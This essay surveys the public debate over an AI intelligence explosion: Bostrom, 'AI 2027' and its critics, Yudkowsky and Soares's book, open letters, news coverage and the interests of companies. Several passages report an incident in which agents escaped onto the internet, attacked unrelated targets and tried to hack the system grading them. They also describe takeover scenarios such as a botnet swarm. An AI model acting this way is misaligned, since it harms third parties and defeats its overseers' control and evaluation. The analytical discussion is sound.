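Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014. It calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, and warned that the leading project might gain enough power to shape the future alone. He also wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". That August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a comparison that reached far more people than the preface did.

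The Economist, the Guardian and the Financial Times reviewed the book respectfully. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more critical in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity, and he thought it fairly easy to give a machine a minimum of ethics. He argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could also work out what people would object to, so its makers could name some admirable people, now dead, and tell it to do nothing those people would have seriously disapproved of.

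Bostrom's book already contained an answer to Davis, which is that a machine may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. Today's language models give Davis some support, since they usually grasp an instruction's intent and follow it. But Stan reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Agents that capable could probably have explained why people would object to these actions.

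Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the machines kill nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, which amounts to the thinking of 15 million people. Algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast, however, because experiments need computing power. This compute bottleneck is mild. With the elasticity of 0.7 that some writers at Epoch AI used, the speedup would be limited to five or six times.

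The story format helped "AI 2027" reach a wide audience. The New York Times covered it on the day of publication, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record to point to. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. But a story gives each event a single date, even when the forecaster spreads the probability over many years. The title stayed "AI 2027" even though Kokotajlo's own middle estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time it was published.

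The most damaging criticism came from titotal, who examined the model behind the dates. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first takes four months, AI can do tasks of any length after 40 months, whether it starts with tasks of an hour or a second. The assumption therefore produces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today.

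Lifland accepted several corrections. He defended a steepening curve by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of task it can complete, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. That is a reason to expect some steepening, but not to think it has already begun. He added that the forecast also drew on judgement. The group later moved its dates back, then brought them forward again in November 2026.

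In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as claiming that the leading companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth will end. An intelligence explosion matters less to the book's case than many readers assumed. Its main point is that developers get only one real try, because methods that seem to work on an AI too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody could then correct the mistake.

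In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and argued that its case depended on "foom". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, disputed this. Collier answered there that "foom" had been too extreme a word, but still held that the story makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

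The one-try argument is the best available answer to Collier because it requires a sudden change only in how much harm a failure would do. Abilities could rise smoothly and still pass the point where an AI can overpower people. However, smooth progress would also bring smaller failures first, like the one at Hugging Face, and developers could learn from them. How much they would learn depends on how much time they have between those failures and that point, so the argument depends on the pace of takeoff after all.

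MacAskill also criticised the book, but his disagreement was limited. He objected to the authors' near-certainty. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he pointed out that he had himself written about the need to slow an intelligence explosion. He was undecided about whether slowing AI development today would help.

Newspaper and magazine reviews often focused on the book's style. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, according to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* thought it should be a wake-up call but found it "a chore to read". In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and added that someone can repeatedly be wrong in predicting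 doom and still be right in the end. Other reviews addressed the book's reasoning. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argued that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, took the case seriously but thought it unproven.

In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes two camps that both want AI to be safe. Moderates think careful language keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI is deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is tired of careful language and might act on a plain warning. Each side believes its message is both true and the better publicity. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the book reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in Britain. People were curious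 enough to buy it, but nobody seems to have measured how many readers it persuaded.

### What a signature means

Four open letters shaped how the public understood what AI researchers believe.

| Date | Organiser | What it asked for | Some who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Stephen Hawking, Musk, Horvitz, Selman |
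| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Musk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon |

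None of the four texts mentions an intelligence explosion, although a research agenda attached to the 2015 letter discusses it among many other subjects. Horvitz and Selman's panel had expressed scepticism about an explosion six years earlier, but they could still sign the letter because its only request was for research the panel had also wanted.

The March 2023 letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might replace people, so its signatories could have quite different fears. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked the first hundred signatories why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Marcus signed although he doubts that language models alone will lead to general intelligence. Yudkowsky, who expected disaster, refused to sign because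 he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

The May 2023 statement is a single sentence, which made it easier for people to sign without agreeing about details. A biologist worried about AI-designed viruses could sign it even if they thought recursive self-improvement was impossible. The sentence gives no probability, but readers supplied one. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes it from memory as saying that AI posed "a significant risk of extinction", and the reviewer opened the book hoping to learn why experts thought so.

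The call for a ban in October 2025 at least names superintelligence, but a signature doesn't show how soon the signer expects it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away gives up little by supporting a ban, and those who expect it soon may be the ones building it. Amodei and Altman signed the statement on extinction but not the call for a ban. Amodei now writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. People evidently decide whether to sign based on what a letter proposes, so a list of signatories is a poor substitute for surveying people directly about an intelligence explosion.

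### News reports in 2009 and 2026

In July 2009 the New York Times reported on the AAAI panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". John Markoff opened the article with self-charging robots, unstoppable computer viruses and military drones. He explained Good's and Vinge's ideas and reported that the panel's scientists generally discounted the possibility of a superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would take from the headline alone.

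Markoff wrote before the panel's interim report was out, so readers could not compare the two. Two days after the newspaper's print edition, Wallach and Allen (2009) listed the panel's members in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* and noted that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how machines could make moral decisions, had attended. Only one of the panel's three groups dealt with loss of control, which makes for more striking headlines than the other groups' subjects, disruptive advances and legal and ethical problems.

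When Hinton, Bengio and others published their paper in September 2026, reports linking to it appeared the same day. Olson (2026) writes near the top of the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion, whereas Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors ask what would happen *if* it did. Further down, under the label "Reality check", Olson qualifies the claim, saying that the outcome is far from certain and listing the obstacles, including limited computing power and slow training runs.

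Journalists in 2026 also had company data to report, which Markoff did not. Stan repeats Anthropic's figure that the share of research and development work AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Such numbers make a story more concrete, but readers can easily infer too much from them. After Anthropic published a chart of this kind, Narayanan objected to the speculation that followed. He wrote that delegating a task to AI differs from automating it, and that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. The highest level on Anthropic's chart, apparently full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

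That autumn, one post reached more people than any of these articles. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views, counting the times it appeared on a screen rather than the people who read it. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Their posts are good evidence that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, but they contain no new measurements that show whether the fear is justified.

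### The argument in newsletters and podcasts

Much of the detailed argument now takes place in newsletters, where writers can publish long objections within days and without an editor's approval. Smith persuaded Naam to write his sceptical article after they had debated the subject privately. He later introduced his readers to another sceptical analysis, in which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress required more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

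On 20 November, Smith questioned the debate's focus. People in San Francisco mostly argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. Smith suspects that this is the wrong frame for AI safety, because people are basing their thinking about safety on one disputed event. He still takes the danger seriously, and in September he had wanted sceptics to be "properly scared".

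Amodei's two reasons for slowing down help to test this view. The first is the feedback loop. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which doesn't depend on a loop. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, proof that an explosion is impossible would remove only the first reason. A debate confined to explosions could therefore leave people unprepared for serious harm from systems only somewhat better than today's.

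The best answer to Smith's post is Cotra's (2026) *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, which appeared nine months earlier. Cotra observes that even people who are relatively relaxed about extinction now often expect AGI within ten years. She argues that they still disagree with the worried about how quickly AGI would transform the physical world. She suggests imagining that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would then make in one year. People who answer "two" will want very different policies from people who answer "a hundred", even if they agree about what AI can do today.

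Cotra's point seems right about urgency, since governments need some view of takeoff speed to decide how early they must act. But they can prepare for cyberattacks by AI agents without such a view, so Smith's point seems right about scope.

Podcasts carry objections from people who don't write papers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host answers readers of his essay on AI research. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that before a machine can improve on a measure, somebody has to define one that it can't cheat, and that Patel had skipped this hard part. Patel replied that AI research already has such measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Those measures are harder to cheat than most, but they cover only part of what makes an AI useful, and Patel says that current models are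 worse than people at almost everything.

Patel had also paid for research of his own. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using up to about $100,000 of computing time. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in basic training than better designs did. Patel thinks this helps his case, because the gains came largely from filtering and generating data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other subjects.

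Debating quickly and informally also has drawbacks. Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate in the autumn of 2026, and Pinker answered with an open letter listing reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied to the arguments but also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Popular discussion can also leave out how superintelligence would come about. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains of a speaker who went straight to the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build one. He compares this to lecturing biologists on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. His criticism of that speaker is fair, though Good, Chalmers and the economists all tried to supply the missing explanation.

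### Who gains from which message

Amodei is the most prominent company leader to argue in public for slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) warned of grave dangers but also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. Anthropic gave the 38-page essay to journalists before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement".

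Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

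Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the plan but believes Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its worries had not led it to delay the sale. Rules requiring every company to do the testing Anthropic already does would add more to its rivals' costs than to its own. Altman and Musk nevertheless welcomed the September proposal, which could mean they found it reasonable or expected it to bind them very little.

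Warning of an intelligence explosion can also help a company by suggesting to investors that its product is immensely powerful. This does not make the warning false, and Amodei's has also had a downside for Anthropic, which has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay hurts the company without knowing its plans.

Those who play down the danger have interests too. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Investors gain most if the public thinks AI is powerful, worth buying and safe without much regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes most new regulation of any industry. On the other side, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute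 depend on donors who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Authors and newsletter writers on all sides need readers.

People's interests matter most when readers can't check their claims. Anyone can check titotal's arithmetic without knowing who he is, but outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, but Karpf doubts that they can while companies choose whom to admit. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would work alongside employees who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the companies paid them equally well, the evaluators would depend on the firms they were judging. He argues that bank supervisors can do similar work because the law requires banks to let them in and the government can impose heavy fines.
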